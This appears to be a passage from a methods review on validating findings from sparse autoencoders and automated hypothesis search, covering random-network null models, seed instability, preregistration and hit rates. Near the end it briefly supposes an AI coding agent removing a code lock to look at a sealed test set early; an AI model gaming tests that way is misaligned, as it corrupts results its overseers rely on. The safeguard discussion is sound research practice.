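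In the policing study, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues told people that a stranger had joined a campaign against defunding the police. Some also learned that the stranger had first read an article supporting the campaign's position. Asked for the stranger's reasons, this group mentioned the article more often, as the original phrase counts had shown. Carlson's search with $k = 5$ also found more mentions of academic authority (up almost 10 points) and of being persuaded by arguments (up about 7). Bursztyn's team had run further experiments to establish these effects. In the ChatGPT study, by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, people with access to the chatbot wrote "I hope this email finds you well" more often, and used more reassuring language and fewer exclamation marks.

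The counts overstate how much the searches discovered because some findings overlap. Three features captured the "finds you well" greeting, and all five findings at $k = 1$ in the policing study concerned citing or reading an article. The agreement with earlier results shows that a search without human guidance can reach conclusions that had previously required hand-coding or extra experiments, but it is not independent replication because Carlson analysed the same answers as the original teams.

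### The dead salmon

Statistical corrections account for chance patterns in the sample. They can't detect when a real pattern has a different source from the one the researcher assumes. More data makes this kind of artefact look stronger.

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods then in common use. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to human emotion, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an equivalent result in BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in its activity correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, at $p < 0.05$.

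A correction would probably remove those correlations. But a simple probe trained on the same activity also predicted sentiment better than guessing, and correction alone doesn't address that result. The probe can do this because random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, and words such as "awful" predict sentiment. Its success therefore doesn't show that the network had learned what sentiment is.

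*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail. In a search with a sparse autoencoder they might look like this:

- **Estimation error.** A feature predicts clicks in one sample by luck. Corrections and larger samples help.
- **Misspecification.** No sum of a few features describes the model's activity well, so even the best autoencoder leaves out what matters.
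- **Non-identifiability.** Two autoencoders rebuild the activity equally well with different features, and nothing in the data favours either.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A researcher shows that a concept can be read from a model's activity, then reports that the model uses it.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the most serious problem. It also affects experiments that switch off parts of a network, because several mechanisms may each be enough to produce the same behaviour. If a model planned its rhymes in two places, disabling just one might change nothing, and a researcher who tested each in turn could wrongly conclude that neither was involved.

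To catch a mismatch, the paper recommends a null model, a system known to lack the thing sought. The researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies, and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 copies match the trained network, $\hat p = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. Twenty copies are enough to bring $\hat p$ below 0.05 if none of them matches the network.

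This test is much harder to pass than a comparison with guessing. With 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. A third experiment, on place names, kept the trained word vectors and randomised the later layers. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates. The trained model's last layers still did clearly better than the randomised ones, so on this task the model had learned something beyond its word vectors.

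When researchers search through thousands of features, the comparison should repeat the whole search. If the best of 16,384 features separates true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.85, the researcher would train an autoencoder on each randomised copy, take the best feature from each, and see how often it reaches 0.85. This accounts for both the number of features and what the words alone reveal, though training twenty more autoencoders takes a lot of compute. Randomising a single block of the network or shuffling the "true" and "false" labels takes less, but these null models answer different questions, and shuffling the labels tests only whether the result could be due to chance.

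The paper does not require a null model for exploratory work, so a researcher may take ideas from any feature. But the researcher needs one before claiming that the network learned the corresponding concept.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models, which are openly available language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

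The labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones in many settings, especially with the larger models. The scores did carry some information, since they fell almost to chance when each word was given a new random vector every time it appeared. In an ordinary random network, "cat" always starts from the same vector, so a feature can respond to "cat" and be labelled accurately.

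Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from the early layers to the late ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, most features activated on only one or a few tokens across layers.

However, researchers at Anthropic had found in 2023 that label scores did separate trained from random single-layer networks, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smaller models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues had found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that language differs from chess. A rare concept often has its own rare word, which a random network passes on, whereas a knight fork has no single symbol on the board. Their paper's original title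 was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title presents the result as a limitation of the scores, and they state that they are not claiming autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the autoencoder instead of the language model, comparing normal autoencoders with versions in which some parts stay at or near their random starting values. The near-random versions scored 0.87 for labels, compared with 0.90 for the normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in a model. The paper attributes part of the detection result to the number of features, since some of the tens of thousands will match a concept by chance.

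These comparisons are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they appear. The version that came closest overall could still turn each feature's direction up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room for real learning. When the encoder stayed completely random, only about 30 per cent of features had label scores above 0.7. The paper calls itself a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders. Its random versions would also be good baselines in a test of discovery. If one of them led to as many confirmed hypotheses about headlines as a normal autoencoder, the hypotheses would still be true, but the success would be due to having many features, not to training.

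### Whether another seed finds the same features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights, then paired up their features. They counted a pair as shared if the two features were activated by similar patterns and added similar patterns to the reconstruction (a cosine of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). In autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features were shared. Smaller autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent, and with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of features still appeared in only one autoencoder.

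The overlap was greater with smaller autoencoders, longer training, and the older design that uses a penalty instead of TopK. Many of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

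If over half the features can change with the seed, researchers have more room to try many autoencoders until they get a desired result than Carlson suggests. Carlson argues that this is unlikely to work because different autoencoders tend to have similar features. Carlson's other safeguard, always using the same default autoencoder, deals with the problem better.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 to examine which features fail to reappear. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. This does not contradict the lower figures, because the model and the autoencoders were smaller and a match required similarity only in what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never.

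Removing the features that almost never returned harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. The features that almost never returned also tended to track spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their labels, compared with 11 per cent for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for stable features.

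Unstable features are not pure noise, though. As a group, they covered much the same region of the model's activity in every autoencoder, but each run divided that region differently. A claim about the region can therefore hold across seeds even when a claim about a single feature does not.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave nearly as good a reconstruction as training on 500 million, but only 2 per cent of features closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a feature would reappear in another training run.

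Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on a model's output. In models that process images, Li removed a feature, then separately removed its match from an autoencoder trained with a different seed, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. None passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. Two features can point the same way and still respond to different parts of an image, so similar directions alone don't establish that an intervention will carry over. Li fixed the pass mark and the random-direction control before measuring these results, and identifies what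 was added later, including the shuffled control.

### Choosing controls for a claim

The right control depends on what the claim is about.

| Claim | Control | Sign of an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines that ask a question draw fewer clicks | Shuffle which headlines won and rerun the search | Hypotheses pass more often than the pass mark allows |
| Republicans say "I ask unanimous consent" more often | Assign made-up parties to members of Congress | The made-up parties also differ |
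| A model has learned to represent rhymes | Repeat the search on networks with random weights | Random networks do as well |
| The "rabbit" feature controls the rhyme | Change other features by the same amount | The rhyme changes as often |
| A feature belongs to the model and not to one autoencoder | Retrain with other seeds | No counterpart has the same effect |

Shuffling should preserve the grouping in the data. In the Congress example, the researcher should shuffle party labels between members, so that all of a member's speeches get the same label. Shuffling labels speech by speech would spread each member's habits of speech across both parties, and the control would not show whether a few talkative members could have produced the difference. In the headline example, testing 20 hypotheses at a significance threshold of 0.0025 should produce any false positives in at most about one shuffled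 run in twenty.

Comparing a feature with those from random weights or other seeds doesn't show whether the headline claim is true, because the test of that claim doesn't use the feature. An unstable feature can lead to a true hypothesis that no other autoencoder would have suggested. If every seed picks up the same quirk in the training headlines, the resulting feature will be stable but may lead to a false hypothesis. Stability is still a reasonable guide to what to test first when tests take a lot of time or money, because features that track fragments of words are less likely to suggest anything worth knowing.

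Instability is more serious for claims about a model's internals. If a researcher reports that a model has a feature for deception, and retraining the autoencoder produces no similar feature, the claim as stated has little support. The researcher could instead claim that a region of the model's activity carries information about deception, then test this with several autoencoders and compare the results with those from random networks.

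Instability also means that a single autoencoder will miss hypotheses that another would have suggested. A researcher can train several and pool their features, but each feature must then pass a stricter test. Going from one autoencoder with 65,536 features to nine would raise the Bonferroni threshold from 4.9 to 5.4 standard errors. The Romano–Wolf procedure would raise it less, because many of the added features would be near-copies of existing ones.

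## Registering the test in advance

Held-out data and a corrected threshold protect a test only if the researcher doesn't choose the test after seeing its result. Suppose a researcher opens the 4,400 held-out headline pairs and finds that headlines with questions won 46 per cent of their deciding pairs, too close to half to be significant. The researcher might then rewrite the judge's prompt because it counted some quoted questions, drop pairs with few clicks, or compare click rates instead of counting wins. Each change is easy to defend, and one of them may bring the p-value below the threshold. With preregistration, the researcher records these choices, with a date, before seeing any results.

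### What a registration fixes

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher fills in a short form on a website such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework, which adds a time stamp. The form asks for the hypothesis, the outcome and how the researcher will measure it, the analyses, the rules for excluding data, the sample size, and whether any data exist already. The researcher can keep the form private until publication. Departures from the plan are acceptable if the final paper lists them and gives the reasons, so a registration doesn't stop anyone from changing a test, but readers can see that it changed.

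Registering a test in advance guards against one error that Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call the garden of forking paths. Even a researcher who runs only one test can make this error, if different data would have led to a different test. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier work on how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least 10 reposts was almost 100 per cent accurate. When the task was changed to predicting the number of reposts, it accounted for only about 35 per cent of the variation. The accuracy on the first task was so high mainly because few posts get 10 reposts. Both analyses are correct, but a researcher who tried both and published only the first would mislead readers.

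The other error is HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), which means presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if it had come first. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* points out that hindsight can lead people to do this unintentionally. HARKing may be common in machine learning, since Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* that researchers present most experiments in the field as confirmatory when they are exploratory. A sparse autoencoder makes HARKing easy, because someone who has just read "asks a question directly to the reader" at the top of a ranked list can quickly think of reasons to have expected it.

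### Registering a generator

A standard preregistration form requires a hypothesis, but when a sparse autoencoder will supply it, the hypothesis doesn't exist yet. The solution is to register the search before it starts, then register the hypotheses before anyone opens the confirmation set.

Hofman and colleagues designed a form of this kind for predictive models. Before training, the researcher states the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. Before testing, the researcher adds the final model, its settings and random seed, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the first part. Six PhD students tried the form in 90-minute sessions, using survey data to predict depression in teenagers. Several had to be reminded to commit to one option instead of listing alternatives. One registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the mean, later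 decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan. Three of the six, when asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, described steps that would reuse the test data. All but one thought the form was valuable, but six students in short sessions can't show that it improves research.

In an automated search, a researcher can register the exact files a test will use. For each external test in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a paper on how language models handle conflicting sources, the researchers listed the system, baseline commands, data, scoring program and hypotheses in one file, with a hash of each, before producing any output. They then ran the test once. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character changes it, so anyone can check later that the files are the same.

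A registration for a new set of headline experiments might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Before the search** | |
| Data | 14,200 new headline pairs, split by experiment: 8,800 for training, 1,000 for validation, 4,400 for confirmation |
| Generator | HypotheSAEs, version and random seed stated; autoencoders with 256 and 32 features |
| Selection | Lasso picks 20 features; the label with the best fidelity score stands; nobody edits or drops a label |
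| Number followed up | All 20 |
| Rivals | A prompted language model and a word-count method, each giving 20 hypotheses from the same training pairs; prompts attached |
| Test | An LLM judge (version and prompt attached) marks every confirmation headline; two-sided test of the win rate in deciding pairs against 50% |
| Pass mark | p < 0.0025, in the predicted direction |
| Too rare to test | Fewer than 100 deciding pairs: reported separately, but still one of the 20 |
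| **Before opening the confirmation set** | |
| Hypotheses | All 60, word for word, with directions; the judge isn't told which method wrote them |
| Files | Hashes of the autoencoders, the code and the confirmation set |
| Changes | Every departure from the first part, with reasons |
| Unplanned findings | Labelled exploratory; each may have one new registered test, on new data |

The rule against editing labels matters because a researcher who discards labels that seem silly is measuring the autoencoder and their own judgement together. That combination can be worth measuring, since people will use the tool that way, but then the researcher has to edit the rival methods' lists in the same way. The researcher also has to fix the prompts for the rival methods in advance. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers often put more effort into tuning their own method than the baselines.

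Some hypotheses turn out to be untestable. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never reclassifies an unscoreable one. Anyone counting hits also has to decide whether to include untestable hypotheses in the total. The specimen includes them, because the generator used one of its 20 places on a concept too rare to test.

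The last line of the specimen follows a rule from *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of how small language models repair their own code. In an earlier registered experiment, two unplanned comparisons showed larger effects than the planned ones, with p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0020. Both would have stayed below 0.05 after correcting for all ten possible comparisons. The researchers still treated them only as new hypotheses and allowed each a single new registered test. Without this limit, a researcher could keep testing a favourite idea until it passed.

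### A failed measure and its replacement

Interpretability researchers have begun to register their own hypotheses. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied feature absorption, in which a sparse autoencoder merges a general concept such as fruit with its members (apple, banana, pear) instead of giving each its own feature. They first worked out when merging should pay. Suppose a text involves $k$ members of a family, and each member's pattern is a shared part plus an individual part of squared size $\alpha^2$. With one feature per member, the autoencoder rebuilds the text perfectly but uses $k$ features. With a single shared feature, it loses the individual parts, which gives an error of $\alpha^2 k$. If every active feature costs $\lambda$, the shared feature is cheaper when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda < \lambda k$, or

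$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

Families with a higher threshold should therefore show less absorption. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 50 families of words from the dictionary database WordNet and ran them through the small model Pythia-160m and a public autoencoder. They scored each family by how often its words had the same strongest feature. They had registered that a correlation of −0.6 or lower between threshold and score would count as a pass, and anything above −0.3 would falsify the prediction. The measured correlation was +0.41, which falsified it.

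They traced much of this to family size. They had calculated the threshold using $K$, the number of members in the family, in place of $k$. By chance, one feature will be strongest for about $1/K$ of the members, which is 0.25 in a family of four and 0.10 in a family of ten. The factor $K/(K-1)$ also falls, from 1.33 to 1.11. Small families therefore get both higher scores and higher thresholds, which raises the correlation even if the autoencoder absorbs nothing. The result also missed the pass mark in other layers, with other ways of estimating the shared direction, and in a larger model.

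Zhang and colleagues then used a discovery set to develop a new measure, which compares how well the autoencoder's patterns match a family's shared direction with how well they match its members' own directions. On the discovery set, the correlations were −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They then fixed the procedure and applied it to families they had not used before, where the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 (75 families) and −0.91 at layer 11 (41 families). When they replaced the true members with words from other families, none of 500 random versions produced correlations as strong.

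This is good evidence that the new measure works on new families. But all the families were tested on the same small model and the same public autoencoders, and the two layers needed different methods for calculating the shared direction, both chosen on the discovery set. The original prediction also remains unconfirmed, since the failure could be due to the measure, the theory or both. The paper's abstract describes only the second measure. Its main text and appendix report the failed one in full, including four dated amendments to the plan, so a careful reader can see that the success followed a failure.

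### A registered reversal

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, predicted that holonomy in the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B would be greater in planes defined by two active autoencoder features than in planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. Holonomy is the amount an arrow has turned after someone carries it around a closed loop while keeping it as straight as possible. The arrow doesn't turn on a flat table, but on a globe, carrying it from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round and back to the pole turns it by 90 degrees. Richards measured the equivalent turning for tiny loops in the model's internal activity.

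The registration set the smallest effect of interest at 25 per cent, or 0.223 on a logarithmic scale, and defined four verdicts. A prediction would be corroborated if its whole 95 per cent interval was above that threshold, falsified if the whole interval was below it, inconclusive if the interval included it, and undefined if the comparison couldn't be made. Across 390 passages, planes with two active features had about a quarter less holonomy (−0.294 on the logarithmic scale, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149). The whole interval was below the threshold, so the prediction was falsified. A prediction about the order of three kinds of plane was undefined because the random planes were not comparable in size with the others.

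The evidence that the prediction failed is stronger than the evidence for the opposite claim. The interval includes −0.223, so a reversal of at least 25 per cent would be inconclusive under the same rule applied in the other direction. The result also doesn't show that meaning reduces holonomy. Registration made the wrong prediction impossible to hide, but it didn't separate meaning from other possible causes. Richards had chosen the two most strongly active usable features for each passage, so the strength of activation may account for the difference. An unregistered check also found that about 40 per cent of the variation in the gap was associated with a distortion in the measuring procedure.

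### Test sets sealed in code

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, ran three registered studies on small networks trained on simulated fluid flow. The studies didn't use sparse autoencoders, but their safeguards would suit a search that does. In the second and third studies, the data-loading program opened the test set only for the frozen evaluation script, and only if the registration was on file and unmodified. Modgil also recorded a hash of every network before testing it, opened each test set once, and marked every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc (an analysis or interpretation chosen after seeing the results).

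The first registered verdict was "not supported", and the other two were "partially supported". In the second study, Modgil predicted that adding a certain penalty during training would make the strength of swirling in the fluid less prominent in a network's activity, by at least 0.20 on a correlation scale, for each of two kinds of network. One kind showed a drop of 0.34 and passed, while the other showed 0.15 and failed. The earlier networks that the hypothesis came from would have passed on the same sealed data, with a drop of 0.26. Modgil learned that those networks were a lucky selection because the registered test used newly trained ones, and sealing the data alone would not have revealed this.

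The third study tested a rule for finding two directions in a network's activity, one that controls the strength of the flow and one that controls its shape. During exploration, the rule had worked in all three networks with the final design. On sealed data, it worked in three of five new networks, one fewer than the registration required. A second rule also worked in three, and at least one of the two rules worked in each of the five networks. Without the registration, a researcher could have reported five out of five. Modgil mentions the combined count but gives it no weight in the verdict.

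### How far these studies show that the practice works

Many registered predictions in recent work on language models have failed. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models express confidence, both original hypotheses failed, and the researchers label nearly everything else exploratory. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports that six of ten predictions were falsified and two were supported. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, predicted that the main direction in a model's representation of emotions would account for more of the variation in larger models, but found that it accounted for less.

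These failures show that researchers in this field can register predictions and publish the ones that go wrong. Registration may not have caused this honesty, because people who choose to register may be unusually willing to report failures anyway. Nobody has compared similar interpretability studies with and without registration to see which findings hold up better. The best evidence, including Modgil's two examples, comes from single studies where readers can see both the registered verdict and the one a more flexible researcher could have reported. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues more generally that a numerical pass mark set in advance stops a researcher from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one.

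The records also vary in quality. Most of these researchers kept their registrations in their own repositories, where dates are easier to alter than on an independent site. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* acknowledges that its registration was internal and relies on reporting every hypothesis for its credibility. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) is an exception, with its fourth study registered on the Open Science Framework alongside a hash of the plan. Under that registration, any recorded departure would make every claim merely descriptive, and the researchers applied this rule when one occurred. Even a detailed plan can leave gaps. Hollowell registered the measures, directions and minimum effects, but settled some grading details later, after seeing each model's values but before grading any comparison.

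The researchers in these studies all tested particular hypotheses. None of them registered a machine's whole list of hypotheses and counted how many were confirmed. The studies support the separate parts of the specimen above, but none of the researchers tried the full procedure on a sparse autoencoder.

### Disputes over the line between exploring and confirming

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, examines 17 supposed benefits of preregistration and rejects the argument for it. If "confirmatory" means "preregistered", it is circular to say that preregistered findings are more credible because they are confirmatory. If it means that the hypothesis came before the result, it isn't clear whose knowledge counts. For example, a researcher may see a result and then find a hypothesis that explains it in an old paper, so the field had the hypothesis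 before the researcher did. Rubin thinks it matters whether the hypothesis was built from the result, and that the timing is irrelevant. Devezer and colleagues, whom Rubin cites, also find the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research problematic.

Rubin's own criterion still rules out most of the evidence that a sparse autoencoder's training data could offer, because the hypotheses come from those data. Rubin would count the training data as evidence for a hypothesis only if somebody had already published it, as with the link between question marks and low readership. But a researcher who looks for earlier support only for the strongest features will still report inflated effects, even if the hypotheses are old.

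Instead of registration, Rubin recommends clear reasons for each hypothesis, open data and code, and checks that the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. If the data are public, readers can see that a researcher tested twenty colours of jelly bean and reported only the green ones. Open data work less well for an automated search, because a published autoencoder shows how many features it has but not how many other autoencoders, labelling prompts and judges the researcher tried and deleted. Rubin also trusts readers to recognise a weak explanation invented after the fact, which is harder now that a language model can write a fluent one for any result. Checks with other judges and analyses are still worth adding to registration, because a judge registered in advance can still be a poor one.

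Van Miltenburg and colleagues also cite Szollosi and colleagues' objection that registration may make research more transparent but doesn't by itself improve reasoning or theory. HiPACE is an example, because its plan committed to a measure with a flaw that a little arithmetic would have revealed. Researchers can reduce this risk by running the whole test on data with no real effect before registering it. For HiPACE, made-up word families of the same sizes would probably have produced a positive correlation too.

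Registration is useful even when the boundary between exploration and confirmation isn't sharp. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* suggests treating the two as ends of a continuum and reporting where each piece of work falls. Hollowell does this by separating analyses that were registered, those that were "pre-stated" (planned after registration but before they were run), and those with no advance plan.

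### Whether registration discourages exploration

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) present the case for and against preregistration as a dialogue in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*. They worry most that supervisors will steer students towards safe hypotheses if registered work looks more trustworthy and is easier to publish. They mention a study of how a multilingual language model transfers knowledge between languages, in which the researchers could hardly have foreseen which differences between languages would matter. They also argue that publicly committing to a prediction may make researchers more eager to defend it, and that people can explore a familiar dataset and then "register" what they already know.

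The first worry is easier to answer for a hypothesis generator, because registration restricts only how the researcher will judge the search's output, not the search itself. Exploratory papers need no registration if they are labeled as exploratory. The worry about familiar data is more serious, since many text collections are public and well studied. Only new data or a confirmation set held by someone else fully solves this problem.

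Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring registration only for confirmatory research where a false positive could do serious harm. In language research, they argue, mistakes usually do little harm and others can correct them quickly. This seems right for a single claim about headlines, where an ordinary held-out test is often enough. But people who compare generators have often built one of them, and their choice of datasets, prompts and pass mark can determine which looks best. Registering these comparisons is worth the effort, even though no single false hypothesis about headlines would do much harm.

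### When software makes the choices

If a fully automated pipeline trains the autoencoder, labels the features, picks 20 and tests them, its code already specifies the analysis, so there might seem to be nothing left to register. Carlson's framework comes close to this, since it tests every feature of a ready-made autoencoder in a fixed way.

Even with an automated pipeline, somebody still chooses the dataset, the outcome and the settings, and automation makes it easy to run everything again. The 0.0025 threshold keeps the chance of any false hit among 20 hypotheses to about 5 per cent for a single run, but over ten runs with different seeds and unrelated hypotheses the chance rises to about 39 per cent. Someone could therefore follow the code exactly in every run and still mislead readers by publishing only the best one. The registration need only give the version of the code, the data,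 the seeds and the number of runs, with a promise to report every run.

When an AI agent runs the experiments, researchers also have to guard the confirmation set from the agent. In Modgil's project, an AI coding agent drafted the registrations, wrote the evaluation code and ran the experiments, while Modgil approved each registration before it took effect. A lock in the code prevents accidental access, but an agent that can edit the code could remove the lock. Publishing the hashes on an outside site would reveal later changes to the files, but not an early look at the data. To prevent an early look, the confirmation set has to stay on a system that the agent can't reach until the list of hypotheses is final.

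## Calculating the hit rate and deciding what rate is good enough

At the end of a registered test, a researcher knows how many hypotheses they followed up and how many were hits. The expected hit rate depends on what fraction of the hypotheses were true, how often the test passes a true hypothesis, and how often it passes a false one.

### The expected hit rate

Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are true, $w$ the test's power and $\alpha$ its false-positive rate. A share $\pi w$ of all candidates will be true and pass, and a share $(1-\pi)\alpha$ will be false and pass anyway. The expected hit rate is therefore

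$$h = \pi w + (1-\pi)\alpha ,$$

and the share of hits that are true is $\pi w / h$.

Carlson's example of a search through 10,000 concepts assumed that the researcher detects all 100 that matter. Suppose instead that the test has 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. It then passes 80 of the 100 that matter and $0.05 \times 9{,}900 = 495$ of the others. Only 80 of the 575 that pass, or about 14 per cent, are really related to the outcome.

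The list is too unreliable to report as findings, but its candidates are much more likely to be true than the original 10,000, of which 1 per cent were true. If the researcher tests all 575 on a confirmation set, with 80 per cent power and a pass mark of 0.0025, about 64 true candidates and one false one will pass, a hit rate of 11 per cent. A stricter search threshold raises the hit rate, as the table shows for 100 real effects of equal strength.

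| Threshold in the search | True features selected | Worthless features selected | Hit rate on the confirmation set | True hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 495 | 11% | 64 |
| 0.01 | 59 | 99 | 30% | 47 |
| 0.001 | 31 | 10 | 61% | 25 |

All three rows describe the same autoencoder and data. Following up fewer features raises the hit rate from 11 to 61 per cent, but reduces the number of real relationships found from 64 to 25. A hit rate therefore means little without the number of hits.

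### The 45 hits of HypotheSAEs

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three rivals on headlines, restaurant reviews and Congressional speeches. BERTopic is a topic model, which sorts texts with similar embeddings into groups. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, has a language model label the network's units, and keeps a label only if it improves the prediction. HypoGeniC shows a language model texts with their outcomes and asks for hypotheses, then asks for more based on the examples it got wrong. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and these are the numbers that were significant on held-out texts:

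| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Congress | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

To count as a hit, a hypothesis had to reach $p < 0.0025$ in a regression that also included the other 19 from the same method. If all 60 of the HypotheSAEs hypotheses had been worthless, about $60 \times 0.0025 = 0.15$ would have passed, so chance accounts for almost none of the 45. Some of the 15 failures may be true as well. Solving the formula for the share of true candidates gives

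$$\pi = \frac{h-\alpha}{w-\alpha} .$$

With a hit rate of 0.75 and an assumed power of 80 per cent, $\pi$ is 0.94, or about 56 of the 60. The real power is unknown and differs between hypotheses, but the calculation shows that a hit rate depends on the confirmation set as well as the generator. The same list tested on a quarter of the texts would have had fewer hits.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for HypotheSAEs' 45 out of 60 is 63 to 84 per cent, and for NLParam's 24 it is 29 to 53 per cent. The difference is 35 percentage points, with an interval of about 18 to 52. These intervals are too narrow because they treat each method's 60 hypotheses as independent, when the hypotheses come from only three datasets and each one's result depends on the others in its regression. For predicting how HypotheSAEs would do on a fourth dataset, there are only three observations. HypotheSAEs came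 first in all three. If all four methods were equally good, a method named in advance would do that about one time in 64, but the team that built HypotheSAEs also chose the datasets.

Hit rates depend heavily on the dataset, so rates from different datasets are not comparable. On restaurant reviews, where almost any complaint goes with a low rating, every method had between 11 and 15 hits out of 20. Headlines for the same article differ much less in how well they do, and there the rival methods had one, three and five hits. A hit rate of 60 per cent, or 12 hits, would be slightly below average on reviews, but on headlines it would be 2.4 times that of NLParam, the best of the rivals there.

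The comparison favored the rival methods by allowing each up to 50 times the cost and running time of HypotheSAEs. Even so, NLParam and HypoGeniC could learn from only 20,000 of the 114,000 excerpts from Congress. HypoGeniC was also at a disadvantage because Movva and colleagues ran it with its default model, GPT-4o-mini, to write hypotheses, while the other methods used the stronger GPT-4o.

### How much of the lead comes from the autoencoder

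HypotheSAEs differs from other methods in how it selects and labels features as well as in its use of an autoencoder, so Movva and colleagues kept those steps and replaced only the autoencoder. In one version, they selected 20 of the 1,536 numbers in the embedding directly. In a second, they first compressed the embedding to 256 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method of summarising data. In a third, they trained a network with 20 hidden units to predict the outcome and labelled those units.

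| Source of the features | Hits out of 60 | Average predictive score | Average label fidelity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 45 | 0.717 | 0.84 |
| Embedding | 30 | 0.706 | 0.55 |
| Hidden units | 27 | 0.699 | 0.64 |
| Principal components | 23 | 0.697 | 0.55 |

HypotheSAEs had 21 more hits than NLParam, and the version that used the raw embedding had six more. Roughly 15 of the 21 extra hits are therefore due to the autoencoder and six to the rest of the procedure. The autoencoder hardly improved the overall prediction, but it was useful for finding ideas. Its features were easier to label and overlapped less, so the same predictive information produced more separate hypotheses.

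### Expert ratings and earlier work

The three social scientists rated only the significant hypotheses from headlines and Congress, which they saw in random order. By majority vote, they found 24 of HypotheSAEs' 30 helpful, 29 clear and 23 both. BERTopic was second, with seven of its 11 rated both helpful and clear. If a hypothesis had also needed both ratings to count as a hit, HypotheSAEs' hit rate on the two datasets would have fallen from 75 to 58 per cent, and BERTopic's from 28 to 18 per cent.

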